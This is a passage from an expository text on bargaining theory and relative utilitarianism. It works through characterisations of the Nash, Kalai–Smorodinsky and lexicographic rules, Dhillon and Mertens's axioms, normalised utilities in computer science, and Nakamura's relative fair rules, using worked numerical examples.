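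Robustness and contraction independence yield Nash's rule, and robustness and individual monotonicity yield the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Neither theorem assumes scale invariance, symmetry or efficiency, and both follow quickly from earlier results. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule each give both people at least half of their maximum achievable utility, so a robust rule does too. This property is called midpoint domination, and Moulin showed that it yields Nash's rule when combined with contraction independence. The two rules also agree on the simple four-cornered sets that Anbarci used, so a robust rule must pick the same outcome there. By Anbarci's theorem, a robust rule that also satisfies individual monotonicity must then be the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

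The definition of robustness refers to both rules, so it cannot be an independent argument for either. The theorems are more useful for identifying where people disagree. If two people accept the range between the rules but defend different ends of it, they must disagree about whether losing options should affect the outcome or whether better options may leave a bargainer worse off.

### Three or more people

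Suppose Ada and Ben divide a day of paid work, and Cal gets the finished product whoever does it. If we set the most utility each person could achieve to 1, the strongly efficient outcomes have the form $(a, 1-a, 1)$. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (½, ½, ½), because Ada and Ben cannot both have more than half. Cal loses half of his utility, although giving him all of it would take nothing from Ada or Ben. If people cannot discard utility, disagreement is the only feasible point with equal shares, so the rule picks (0, 0, 0).

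This waste cannot occur with two people and a convex set, because we proved above that no feasible point improves on $(s, s)$ for either person. With three or more people, avoiding it requires giving up another property. Roth proved that no single-valued rule for such groups satisfies strong efficiency, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together.

His proof uses the same example. Strong efficiency requires Cal to get 1. Now let the feasible set grow to include every combination in which nobody gets more than 1 and the three utilities sum to at most 2. The most each person could get is still 1, so by restricted monotonicity Cal must still get 1. But the new set is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency give each person ⅔. This contradiction doesn't depend on scale invariance, so dropping scale invariance would not remove it.

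The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies monotonicity but only weak efficiency. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, restores strong efficiency by continuing where the original rule stops. The lexicographic version raises everyone's share at the same rate until some people can gain no more without someone else losing. It then fixes those people's utilities and keeps raising the others' shares, repeating the process until nobody can gain. Ada and Ben stop at ½ and Cal continues to 1, so the outcome, (½, ½, 1), is no longer proportional to what each person could achieve.

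Imai showed that only this rule satisfies strong efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, contraction independence for sets with the same achievable utilities, and a weaker form of individual monotonicity. In Driesen's version, the last axiom protects a person only if expanding the set leaves the combinations of utilities available to the others unchanged. In Roth's example, the larger set allows Ada and Ben to have 1 each, which was impossible before, so the axiom does not apply to Cal and his utility may fall from 1 to ⅔.

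In larger groups, some members can gain by reopening an agreement. Suppose nobody can get more than 1, and the utilities of Ada, Ben and Cal must satisfy $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 \le 2$. Both versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule pick (½, ½, ½). If Ada leaves with her ½, Ben and Cal can reach any point with $2x_2 + x_3 \le 1.5$. Ben can now get at most 0.75 and Cal can still get 1, so equal shares of these maximums would give Ben 0.45 and Cal 0.6. Cal would therefore gain by renegotiating with Ben.

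Nash's rule picks (⅔, ⅓, ⅔) here, and if Ada leaves with her ⅔, it gives Ben and Cal the same amounts as before. Terje Lensberg showed in 1988 that this holds in general. Driesen replies that the second negotiation is a poor test of the first when people's aspirations matter, because Ada's departure lowered Ben's maximum but not Cal's. So Driesen requires consistency only when both remaining people's maxima change in the same proportion. The lexicographic rule and versions of it in which people's shares rise at fixed but unequal rates satisfy this condition. Driesen's argument makes sense if aspirations drive bargaining, but it doesn't help a group that wants an agreement its members have no reason to reopen.

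### Levelling down without lotteries

In the two-point problem, where Ada and Ben can reach (4, 1) or (2, 2) but cannot draw lots, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (2, 1). Moving to either of the two points would double one person's utility without lowering the other's, but would make the shares unequal. The outcome (2, 1) is still weakly efficient because no feasible outcome is better for both people.

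The waste can be far greater. In a convex set, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of $n$ people at least $1/n$ of the most they could achieve, because an equal lottery over everyone's favourite outcomes already gives them that much. Without convexity, this guarantee fails. If Ada and Ben can reach only (100, 1), (1, 100) and the points below them, the rule picks (1, 1), and each gets one per cent of the most they could achieve.

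Nakamura shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies weak efficiency, scale invariance, strong symmetry and contraction independence limited to equal achievable utilities. The last axiom applies only when all the people have equal achievable utilities both before and after the feasible set shrinks, even if the level falls. If Ada and Ben would split 100 dollars evenly, they must still do so when each person's share is capped at 60 dollars, but the axiom doesn't require this when only Ada's share is capped. Xu and Yoshihara's version of the result instead limits the axiom to cases where each person's achievable utility stays the same. Both versions hold for any number of people.

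To prove the theorem, we normalise the problem so that everyone's achievable utility is 1, and again let $s$ be the largest feasible equal share. Take the set of all points at which nobody gets more than 1 and at least one person gets $s$ or less. This set contains the whole problem, because if some feasible point gave everyone more than $s$, people could discard utility until they had an equal share larger than $s$, which contradicts the definition of $s$. The new set is symmetric, so strong symmetry and weak efficiency require the rule to pick only $(s, \dots, s)$ from it. That point is feasible in the original problem, and everyone's achievable utility is 1 in both sets, so the limited contraction axiom requires the rule to pick it there too.

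This proof does not use monotonicity. Xu and Yoshihara point out that, among problems with the same achievable utilities, the rule's choices are consistent with a single ranking of outcomes. This partly answers the complaint that an arbitrator who follows the rule will rank the same two outcomes differently in different problems. Such reversals happen only when people's achievable utilities change relative to one another, which is exactly when a supporter of equal shares thinks the ranking should change.

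Strong symmetry forces the waste, because it requires equal utilities in the symmetric version of the two-point problem, where Ben's numbers are doubled. Someone who would rather accept unequal shares than waste utility can use the rules in *Nonconvex n-person bargaining* (2003), which generalise the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to non-convex sets but satisfy strong efficiency. They maximise the smallest share, which in the two-point problem is 50 per cent at both (4, 1) and (2, 2), so the two outcomes tie. The paper proves that, under suitable smoothness conditions, a typical problem has only one outcome that maximises the smallest share. If Ben's preferred outcome were (2.1, 2) instead of (2, 2), the smallest share would be 52.5 per cent there and 50 per cent at (4, 1), so the rules would select Ben's preferred outcome.

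## Relative utilitarianism: add up the shares

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises people's shares even where a small sacrifice by one person would bring another a large gain. Relative utilitarianism maximises the sum of the shares instead:

$$F(X) = \arg\max_{x \in X}\left(\frac{x_1}{b_1} + \dots + \frac{x_n}{b_n}\right).$$

Relative utilitarianism puts each person's utility on a scale from 0, at disagreement, to 1, at the most they could achieve, and maximises the sum of these shares. Rescaling a person's original utility leaves their share unchanged, so the rule is scale-invariant, unlike ordinary utilitarianism, which maximises $x_1 + \dots + x_n$.

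In the tariff negotiation with the risk-averse candidate, each side can achieve a utility of at most 1, so relative and ordinary utilitarianism both maximise $x_1 + 1 - x_1^2$. The derivative, $1 - 2x_1$, is zero at $x_1 = 0.5$, so the outcome is (0.5, 0.75), at a tariff of 25 per cent. If we multiply the candidate's utility by 10, relative utilitarianism picks (5, 0.75), and the tariff is still 25 per cent. Ordinary utilitarianism then maximises $x_1 + 1 - (x_1/10)^2$, which rises all the way to $x_1 = 10$, so it picks (10, 0), a tariff of 100 per cent.

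The candidate gets 50 per cent of its achievable utility and the Union 75 per cent, a wider gap than under Nash's rule. At Nash's outcome, a small shift in either direction raises one side's utility by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Under relative utilitarianism, the gain and the loss are instead equal in percentage points of the most each side could achieve, so a unit of utility counts for more when it goes to someone who could achieve less. In the workshop problem, where every division of the ten hours ties, a dollar for Ben counts twice as much as a dollar for Ada because the most he could earn is half the most she could.

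The average share is always at least $1/n$, because giving one person their maximum brings the total to 1. But no individual has such a guarantee, and in the almost triangular problem one person's share was only one per cent.

Nakamura derives the rule from an axiom of separability. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, recommend it to arbitrators because it agrees with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. When an arbitrator must award an indivisible item, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule favour a coin toss over an outright award, but relative utilitarianism does not.

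### Ranking alternatives for a whole society

Most research on relative utilitarianism concerns social rankings, where there may be no disagreement point. Each person's scale then runs from 0 for their worst alternative to 1 for their best.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all rank lotteries as von Neumann and Morgenstern require, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. He left the weights open. Börgers and Choo point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017) that these weights may even depend on people's preferences, so a planner could almost ignore people with bad taste or give extra weight to people with unusual preferences.

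In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) determined the weights by relaxing the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent social ranking can respect unanimous preferences, avoid dictatorship and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under his independence condition, society's ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how people rank those two. This condition concerns changes in people's preferences, whereas Nash's axiom of the same name concerns changes in the feasible set.

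Peitler and Schlag use an example from Pearce to show what Arrow's condition excludes. Under one option, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer the first option, and Arrow's condition forbids us to treat this differently from a four-to-one vote about ice cream. To judge how much is at stake for each child, we would need to know how they compare these options with others, such as dying themselves. Arrow himself acknowledged, in a remark that opens Dhillon and Mertens's paper, that if comparisons between people are to rest on their preferences, they must violate his condition.

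Their main change, Dhillon and Mertens explain, is to let the social ranking respond to the intensity of preferences. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, names their axioms, which amount roughly to the following:

- Individualism: if everyone is indifferent between all alternatives, so is society.
- Non-triviality: society is not indifferent in every case.
- No ill will: society does not simply take the side opposite to people's wishes.
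- Monotonicity: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, and someone who had no preferences comes to prefer the first, society does not come to prefer the second.
- Continuity: small changes in people's preferences do not cause large changes in society's.
- Anonymity: it does not matter who holds which preferences.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: if everyone is indifferent between an alternative and the same lottery over the others, changes in how people value that alternative do not affect society's ranking of the others, as long as it stays redundant.

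The last axiom brings in the 0–1 scale. The others lead to a weighted sum in which each person's weight can still depend on that person's own preferences. Suppose Sarah gives France 1, Alaska 0.5 and home 0, and her value for Alaska then rises to 0.7. If Alaska is redundant before and after the change, the axiom requires society's ranking of the other alternatives to stay the same. Sarah's numbers for those alternatives have not changed, so her weight cannot change either.

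A chain of such steps can lead from any preferences to any others. For example, to make Alaska her favourite, we raise it until it ties with France and then lower France. Her best alternative stays at 1 and her worst at 0, so her weight is constant on this scale. It would not be constant if we made her utilities sum to 1, because raising Alaska would then lower her utility for France. Anonymity makes everyone's weight the same.

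Even relative utilitarianism can be discontinuous. In an example from Börgers and Choo, one person's utilities for three alternatives are $(1, 0.5 + \varepsilon, 0)$ and another's are $(0, 0.5 - 0.5\varepsilon, 1)$, so the totals are $(1, 1 + 0.5\varepsilon, 1)$. The middle alternative is best for any positive $\varepsilon$, however small, but all three tie when $\varepsilon = 0$. Dhillon and Mertens therefore use a more intricate version of the continuity axiom. They still need the axiom, because without it people's weights could depend on how many others share their preferences.

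### Other routes to equal weights

Börgers and Choo infer the weights from a planner's choices. Suppose Ada and Ben each have some chance of getting their best outcome and otherwise get their worst. Börgers and Choo ask how far the planner would lower Ada's chance to raise Ben's by one percentage point. Separability requires that the answer depend only on Ada's and Ben's preferences, which rules out extra weight for unusual tastes. An axiom about redundant alternatives rules out a penalty for bad taste. With anonymity, the answer must always be one percentage point. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people. Börgers and Choo offer their axioms as a description of a planner's choices and do not argue that planners ought to satisfy them.

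Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, need only a single set of preferences. They add to Harsanyi's axioms the requirement that society be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference by the equivalent change in a person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. This makes the 0–1 scale a premise, which Karni and Weymark call a normative judgement. The scale treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

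They need such a judgement because of an objection that Amartya Sen raised against Harsanyi, and which Weymark later formalised. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent choices between lotteries, and nothing in the theory shows they measure how well off people are. The other axiom systems also determine how a planner must weigh preferences, but they do not show that equal steps on the 0–1 scale are equal gains in welfare.

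Two earlier derivations rely on special sets of alternatives. Karni's 1998 derivation also uses an impartiality axiom, but applies it to allocations that can give each person a different alternative. Segal's 2000 derivation holds people's preferences fixed and varies the bundle of goods they have to divide. Because a society can leave the whole bundle undistributed, everyone's scale has a natural zero.

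### When people disagree about the odds

All these results assume that people agree on the probabilities. Suppose, using Brandl's numbers, that Ada and Ben are each 90 per cent sure of winning a contest against the other. For both, winning is worth 1 and losing 0, while a settlement is worth 0.9 to Ada and 0.8 to Ben. Ada is indifferent between the contest and the settlement, and Ben prefers the contest, but only because each expects the other to lose.

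Brandl's rule averages people's beliefs and adds up their 0–1 utilities. The average belief gives Ada and Ben an even chance of winning. The contest is worth a total of 1 whoever wins, and the settlement is worth 1.7, so the rule picks the settlement, although neither prefers it. In 2019 Yves Sprumont had characterised a version that adds up the utility each person expects under their own beliefs. That version gives the contest 1.8, so it picks the contest.

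Brandl derives the averaging rule from an independence axiom modelled on Dhillon and Mertens's, a monotonicity axiom and four milder conditions. The monotonicity axiom applies only when a person's belief and society's assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of the options in question. In Ada and Ben's case the probabilities differ, so the axiom does not require society's preference to reflect Ben's enthusiasm for the contest.

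But averaging beliefs can waste information. Suppose three horses have equal chances in a race. Ada then learns that the first cannot run, and Ben learns that the second cannot. Together, these facts imply that the third will win, but averaging Ada's and Ben's beliefs gives it only a 50% chance. Brandl replies that the problem disappears if they tell each other what they know.

### Options that nobody would choose

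The couple from the earlier example can go to the park, worth (4, 1), go to the cinema, worth (1, 3), or stay at home, worth (0, 0). On the 0–1 scale, the park totals 1 + ⅓, or about 1.33, and the cinema totals ¼ + 1, or 1.25, so the park ranks first. Adding a walk in a hailstorm, worth (−8, 0), reverses the ranking, even though neither person would choose it. The first person's scale now runs from −8 to 4, which raises the cinema from 0.25 to 0.75 for that person and its total to 1.75, while the park stays at 1.33.

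Arrow made this objection in 1951. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, recall that he called the method "extremely unsatisfactory".

In bargaining, the hailstorm has no effect, because home is the disagreement point and the first person would refuse anything worse. But a new favourite can still change the choice. If a concert worth (8, 0) becomes available, the first person's maximum utility doubles from 4 to 8. The totals are then 0.83 for the park, 1.125 for the cinema and 1 for the concert, so the rule switches from the park to the cinema. The first person's utility falls from 4 to 1 because a better option for them became available. Relative utilitarianism therefore violates both contraction independence and individual monotonicity. Ranking by products avoids this problem because it does not use anyone's maximum, but it still needs a zero point for each person's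 utility.

Dhillon and Mertens, whom Brandl quotes, propose fixing the scale before anyone lists the options. They would set each person's 0 and 1 at the worst and best alternatives in a "universal" set, "limited only by feasibility and justice". If the hailstorm and the concert belong to that set, adding them to the list doesn't change the scale. But someone has to decide what justice allows, and that decision affects everyone's weight. Allowing a person a more extravagant best outcome makes each of their ordinary gains count for less.

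Peitler and Schlag defend two scales for different purposes, one using only the options on the menu and the other using every option possible in the setting, whether or not it is currently available. They derive both from Arrow-like axioms by exempting what they call comparable alternatives. An alternative is comparable if each person finds it exactly as good as some other alternative or a lottery over the others, which may differ from person to person. On either scale, only an option that extends somebody's range can change the ranking of the rest.

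They recommend the menu scale for bargaining, because a fair compromise should ignore proposals that someone would refuse. The menu scale has a serious drawback when there are only two options. Everyone who cares then gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a majority vote. In the kindergarten it chooses the extra toys by four to one. The wider scale also includes the possibility of the four children's own deaths. If losing one toy costs each of them a thousandth of their range, saving the fifth child wins by 4.996 to 4.

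Peitler and Schlag recommend the wider scale for public policy. Their example is a monopolist that sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If the firm is allowed to charge the two groups different prices, students pay 20 dollars and adults pay 35. If it must charge a single price, everyone pays 30. The single price raises total consumer surplus (what the product is worth to buyers minus what they pay) from 71,250 to 82,500 dollars. Adults gain 18,750 dollars and students lose 7,500.

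Peitler and Schlag measure each group's surplus as a share of what it would have if the firm charged only its production cost, which is zero here. That maximum is 40,000 dollars for students and 245,000 for adults. A single price lowers the students' share from 25 to about 6 per cent and raises the adults' from 25 to about 33 per cent, so relative utilitarianism favours separate prices. If adults compensated students for their loss, both groups could be better off under the single price, but governments rarely arrange such transfers.

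Gonczarowski and Segev use a third scale, which runs from each person's worst to best outcome among those that are strongly efficient when lotteries are available. For the couple, that is from 1 to 4 for the first person and from 1 to 3 for the second. Neither the hailstorm nor staying at home affects the scale, which meets Arrow's objection about options that are worse for everyone. The park and the cinema now tie, since each gives one person a share of 1 and the other a share of 0. Adding the concert still changes the scale, because the concert is efficient. The park's total then falls to about 0.76, while the cinema's stays at 1.

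They use this scale to measure an outcome's inefficiency, defined as the average normalised utility that people lose compared with the best possible total. Gonczarowski and Segev prove that six axioms determine this measure except for its unit. One of the axioms is an independence condition that applies only when removing options leaves both ends of everyone's scale unchanged. The existing axioms for relative utilitarianism determine only a ranking, not whether one outcome is twice as inefficient as another.

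### Why computer scientists normalise utilities

Computer scientists who study voting and the allocation of goods often want to prove that a procedure achieves at least some fraction of the best possible total utility. If one person's utilities can be a million times as large as everyone else's, a procedure that lacks this information may achieve almost none of that total. Researchers therefore often assume normalised utilities.

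*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons for normalising utilities and calls this one somewhat "self-serving". Normalisation also gives everyone an equal say and prevents people from gaining influence by inflating all their numbers, although they can still misreport how much they prefer one item to another. Another reason is that we may care what fraction of their maximum happiness people attain. Aziz notes that raising the smallest normalised utility serves this aim, which favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky approach over adding up shares.

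A common assumption is that each person's values for all the items sum to 1. If values add up and any one person could receive everything, each person's maximum achievable utility is 1, so utilities are shares of that maximum. If each person receives only one item, the maximum can differ between people. Someone who likes ten items equally can achieve only 0.1, while someone who wants a single item can achieve 1.

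Gonczarowski and Segev apply their frontier scale to the one-item case. In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in random order to pick their favourite remaining item. The procedure can be inefficient because it ignores how strongly people prefer one item to another. Gonczarowski and Segev prove that the average loss never exceeds about 0.693. They also show that no other procedure that uses only people's rankings and gives them no reason to lie can reduce the worst-case loss by more than 28 per cent.

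Aziz adds a justification that does not require comparing people's utilities. Suppose an outcome achieves 80 per cent of the largest possible normalised total. If we cut everyone's utility from any alternative by 20 per cent, that alternative cannot be at least as good as the first outcome for everyone and better for someone. Otherwise, its total before the cut would exceed the largest possible total. This guarantee holds however we rescale people's utilities. But the proof also works for any other positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer the 0–1 scale.

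## The whole class of rules that depend only on shares

Relative utilitarianism adds people's shares, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises them. Nash's rule is equivalent to multiplying them, because dividing each person's utility by their maximum changes every Nash product by the same factor. Nakamura describes the whole class of rules that rank outcomes by people's shares and treat everyone alike, and gives a moral argument for using shares.

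### Rewarding effort

Ann and Bob have a fixed amount of capital to divide, and each uses their part to produce goods for their own consumption. Ann is much more productive. If she owes this to innate talent or rich parents, Nakamura thinks Bob should get extra capital to make up for it. But if their talents are nearly equal and they had the same opportunities to learn, Bob has presumably made less effort. Nakamura holds him responsible for the result, so Ann should get more capital than she would if we compensated Bob.

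Nakamura measures Ann's ability by her achievable utility, which is what she could produce if she dictated the division. Unlike Nash, he assumes that we can compare her utility with Bob's. Scale invariance then becomes a judgement about what people deserve, rather than a consequence of units being arbitrary. On this view, if Ann works harder and doubles everything she could achieve, she should receive twice as much.

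People who believe utilities are comparable can accept this defence of the axiom, but it covers only some problems. If Ada and Ben divide 100 dollars that neither earned, each has an "ability" of 100. If Ben can give Ada what he produces, his effort raises her achievable utility as well as his own. The argument works best when people produce only for themselves and have had equal opportunities.

The axiom also fixes the size of the reward. In the workshop problem, where Ada earns 10 dollars an hour and Ben 5, equal shares give them five hours each, while equal earnings would give Ada three hours and twenty minutes. For anyone who wants to hold people partly responsible for their abilities, Nakamura suggests replacing the share $x_i/b_i$ with $x_i/b_i^{\,p}$, where $p$ lies between 0 and 1. Equalising these ratios with $p = ½$ would give Ada about 4.1 hours, so she would earn about 41 dollars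 and Ben about 29. Such a rule is scale-invariant only if $p$ is 1, and Nakamura leaves open which axioms would single it out.

### From choices to a ranking of shares

Nakamura's first theorem uses four axioms. The first two are scale invariance and anonymity. The third is a form of efficiency between weak and strong, which requires that the rule never pick an outcome when another is better for everyone, and that at least one of the outcomes it picks be strongly efficient. The fourth is the contraction axiom from his theorem on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, limited to problems where everyone has the same achievable utility.

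A rule satisfies these axioms if and only if it always picks the outcomes whose shares come highest in some fixed ranking with the following properties:

- It can compare any two lists of shares, and its comparisons never run in a circle.
- It is symmetric, so reshuffling a list among the people does not change its rank.
- It is homogeneous, so multiplying two lists by the same positive number does not change which ranks higher.
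- A list that gives everyone more ranks higher, and a list that gives nobody less never ranks lower.

The proof builds the ranking from simple problems. To compare (1, 0.3) with (0.6, 0.6), we take the smallest symmetric feasible set that contains both, which is everything at or below (1, 0.3), (0.3, 1) or (0.6, 0.6). One list ranks at least as high as the other if the rule picks it from this set. Relative utilitarianism picks (1, 0.3) and its mirror image, because their sum of 1.3 is more than 1.2. Nash's rule picks (0.6, 0.6), because its product of 0.36 is more than 0.3.

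The rule must pick a strongly efficient point, and every such point in the set is one of the two lists or a reshuffling of one. By anonymity, if the rule picks a reshuffling, it also picks the list itself, so it picks at least one of the two lists. To show that comparisons never form a cycle, we put three lists and their reshufflings into one set. The rule picks at least one of the three, and contraction independence makes each pairwise comparison agree with that choice. The limited axiom is enough here because everyone has the same achievable utility in a symmetric set. Homogeneity follows from scale invariance with the same factor for everyone.

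If everyone has the same achievable utility in a problem, we can make the problem symmetric by adding every reshuffling of its outcomes. By anonymity, the rule's choice from the enlarged set includes at least one outcome from the original problem. Contraction independence then lets us shrink the enlarged set either to the original problem or to a single pair of lists. The rule's choice in the original problem must therefore agree with the pairwise comparisons, so it consists of the highest-ranked outcomes. For any other problem, we can normalise so that everyone has the same achievable utility, then use scale invariance to convert the choice back to the original units.

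The limited contraction axiom still excludes some reasonable rules. Suppose a rule takes the outcomes that give everyone at least half of their maximum and picks the one with the largest sum of shares. If the best outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.45), (0.45, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6), the rule picks (0.6, 0.6), because only that outcome gives both people half. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are removed, each person's maximum falls to 0.8. The shares at (0.8, 0.45) are now 1 and about 0.56, which add up to more than the two shares of 0.75 at (0.6, 0.6), so the rule no longer picks (0.6, 0.6). Its ranking of shares is not homogeneous, because the threshold stays at one half when all shares rise proportionally. The version of the axiom that Xu and Yoshihara used for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would permit this switch, because it applies only when nobody's maximum changes.

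If small changes in the problem must not cause sudden changes in the choice, we can replace the ranking with a continuous function $W$, and the rule becomes

$$F(X) = \arg\max_{x \in X} W\!\left(\frac{x_1}{b_1}, \dots, \frac{x_n}{b_n}\right).$$

This is Nakamura's second theorem. He constructs $W$ by finding the equal share that ties with each list. For (1, 0.3), that equal share is 0.65 under relative utilitarianism, about 0.55 under Nash's rule, and 0.3 if only the smallest share counts. A rule that compares the smallest shares first and breaks ties with the next smallest ranks the lists but has no such function. It ranks (1, 0.3) above (0.3, 0.3) but below every larger equal share, so no equal share ties with it.

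All rules in the class select the same outcomes in some problems. Suppose Ada and Ben must choose between (4, 1) and (2, 2) without lotteries. The shares are (1, ½) for the first outcome and (½, 1) for the second. A symmetric ranking ranks these equally, so every rule in the class picks both outcomes.

The class also excludes some standard rules. In the tariff problem, the Perles–Maschler rule gives the candidate 0.630 and the Union 0.603. Every rule in the class must rank the swapped shares, (0.603, 0.630), equally with these, but (0.604, 0.635) is feasible and gives both parties more than the swapped shares do, so no rule in the class can pick the Perles–Maschler outcome. This argument again uses the Suppes–Sen principle, but applies it only to shares instead of to utilities in every possible unit.

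The class includes the rule that maximises the largest share, so judging everyone by their share does not guarantee proportional outcomes. It only ensures that a given share counts equally whoever has it.

### Relative fair rules

Nakamura adds two axioms to exclude rules that favour inequality and to narrow the class further. Both apply only when everyone has the same achievable utility.

Compromisability requires that if the rule picks two outcomes and some mixture of them is feasible, it must also pick the mixture or something at least as good for everyone. This rules out maximising the largest share, because in a normalised version of the workshop problem that rule picks (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (½, ½).

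Equal addition independence requires that if every outcome improves by the same amount for everyone, the choice should move up by that amount and otherwise stay the same. Nash's rule violates this. It picks (0.6, 0.6) over (1, 0.3), but if we add 1 to everything, it picks (2, 1.3) over (1.6, 1.6), because the product of the utilities is 2.6 for the first and 2.56 for the second. A supporter of Nash's rule would not be troubled by this, since going from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles a person's utility, while going from 1.3 to 1.6 raises it by only 23 per cent.

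The rules that satisfy all seven axioms are the relative fair rules:

$$F(X) = \arg\max_{x \in X}\ \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\frac{x_i}{b_i}.$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ is a closed, convex and symmetric set of weight vectors, each summing to 1. Nakamura imagines a planner who computes the weighted sum of people's shares for each vector in $\mathcal{W}$ and judges the outcome by the lowest sum. The lowest sum comes from weights that favour people with small shares, so a larger $\mathcal{W}$ means a stronger aversion to inequality.

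For two people, these rules have a simple form. The weight on one person can range from $1-k$ to $k$, and the lowest sum always puts $k$ on the smaller share. The rule therefore maximises

$$k \times \text{smaller share} + (1-k) \times \text{larger share},$$

where $k$ is between ½ and 1. At ½ this is relative utilitarianism, and at 1 only the smaller share counts.

In the tariff problem, the candidate has the smaller share at any tariff below 38.2 per cent. With a weight of 0.55 on the smaller share, the rule picks a tariff of 37.3 per cent, which gives shares of about (0.611, 0.627). Relative utilitarianism picks a tariff of 25 per cent. At weights of about 0.553 or more, the rule makes the shares exactly equal. Relative utilitarianism fails worst in the nearly triangular problem, where it gives one person only 1 per cent of their maximum. A weight of 0.51 on the smaller share is enough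 to make the shares equal there.

With more people, the rules can vary more. A rule might give the smallest share the most weight, the next smallest less, and so on. Nakamura also proposes taking the average share and subtracting $\theta$ times the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the shares. In a group of $n$, $\theta$ must not exceed $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, because otherwise a list can score lower than another in which everyone has less. Nakamura allows any $\theta$ from 0 to 1, which is right only for two people. With three people and $\theta = 1$, for example, the list (0.1, 0.1, 1) scores about −0.02, while (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) scores 0.05.

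### The two extremes

Relative maximin uses every possible list of weights, so it maximises the smallest share. For two people, it picks the same outcome as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule on convex sets. Without convexity, it keeps ties that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule breaks. When Ada and Ben can reach (4, 1) or (2, 2), it picks both of these, (2, 1), and every point between (2, 1) and either of them. With three or more people, such ties can occur even on convex sets. In the example where Ada and Ben divide a day of work and Cal gets the product, relative maximin allows Cal any share from ½ to 1.

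Nakamura derives relative maximin by adding a principle due to Peter Hammond to the axioms of his second theorem. The principle applies when everyone has the same achievable utility. If the rule picks an outcome, and another outcome narrows the gap between two people without reversing it and leaves everyone else unaffected, the rule must pick the second outcome too. This is severe. A rule that picks shares of (1, 0.3) must also pick (0.32, 0.31) if it is available, even though one person loses 68 percentage points and the other gains only one.

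For relative utilitarianism, Nakamura instead adds equal addition independence and separability. Separability requires that people who have the same share in two outcomes not affect which outcome ranks higher. Consider a rule for three people that gives the smallest share a weight of 3, the middle one 2 and the largest 1. Ada and Ben can have shares of (0.2, 0.6) or (0.32, 0.4). If Cal has 1 either way, the weighted totals are 2.8 and 2.76, so the rule ranks the first option higher. If Cal has 0.1 either way, they are 1.3 and 1.34, so it ranks the second higher. The rule violates separability because Cal's share changes the ranking even though it is the same in both options.

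With only two people, the axiom excludes no sensible rule. If Ben has the same share in both outcomes, any such rule prefers the outcome that gives Ada more, whatever Ben's share is. Every rule that maximises a weighted sum of the smaller and larger shares, with positive weights, therefore satisfies all of Nakamura's axioms, even if the weights differ.

Peitler gives a characterisation that works for any number of people, including two. Four of its axioms are scale invariance, anonymity, strong efficiency and contraction independence for sets with unchanged achievable utilities. The other two come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Under the first, an outcome that the rule picks when people cannot draw lots must still be among its choices when they can. Under the second, if the rule picks two outcomes from a convex set, it must also pick every lottery between them.

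The proof is short for two people. Suppose the feasible outcomes, measured in shares, are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), $(1, c)$ and $(c, 1)$. Efficiency and anonymity require the rule to select both $(1, c)$ and $(c, 1)$. If lotteries become available, the rule must still select both, and therefore the whole line between them, where the shares sum to $1 + c$. Any normalised problem fits inside such a set if we choose $c$ so that $1 + c$ is the largest total feasible in that problem. Each person's maximum utility is 1 in both sets, so by contraction independence the rule selects exactly the outcomes in the normalised problem with the largest total.

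Peitler limits contraction independence because removing a person's best outcome changes the scale on which we measure that person's share in every other outcome. Supporters of equal shares give the same reason.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies every axiom for relative fair rules except the efficiency axiom, because it may reject all strongly efficient outcomes. Nakamura shows that, for two people, requiring only weak efficiency adds just the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to the class. This is because adding a constant and rescaling can turn any pair of unequal shares into any other pair with the same order. If a rule levels down from $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ to the smaller number for both people in one case, it must do so in every case. Three shares have too many degrees of freedom for this argument, and whether the result extends to larger groups is an open question.

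### The same class written with products

A companion paper by Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, describes the rules of the second theorem in a way that resembles Nash's. Each of them maximises an expression of the form

$$\max_{c \in C}\ \min_{w}\ c(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i}{b_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

We can think of an arbitrator who consults several experts. For each list of weights $w$, each expert computes the weighted product of the shares and multiplies it by a number $c(w)$, which is larger for weights the expert finds less plausible. The expert reports the lowest result, and the arbitrator adopts the highest report. The weights that produce the adopted report can therefore differ from one outcome to another.

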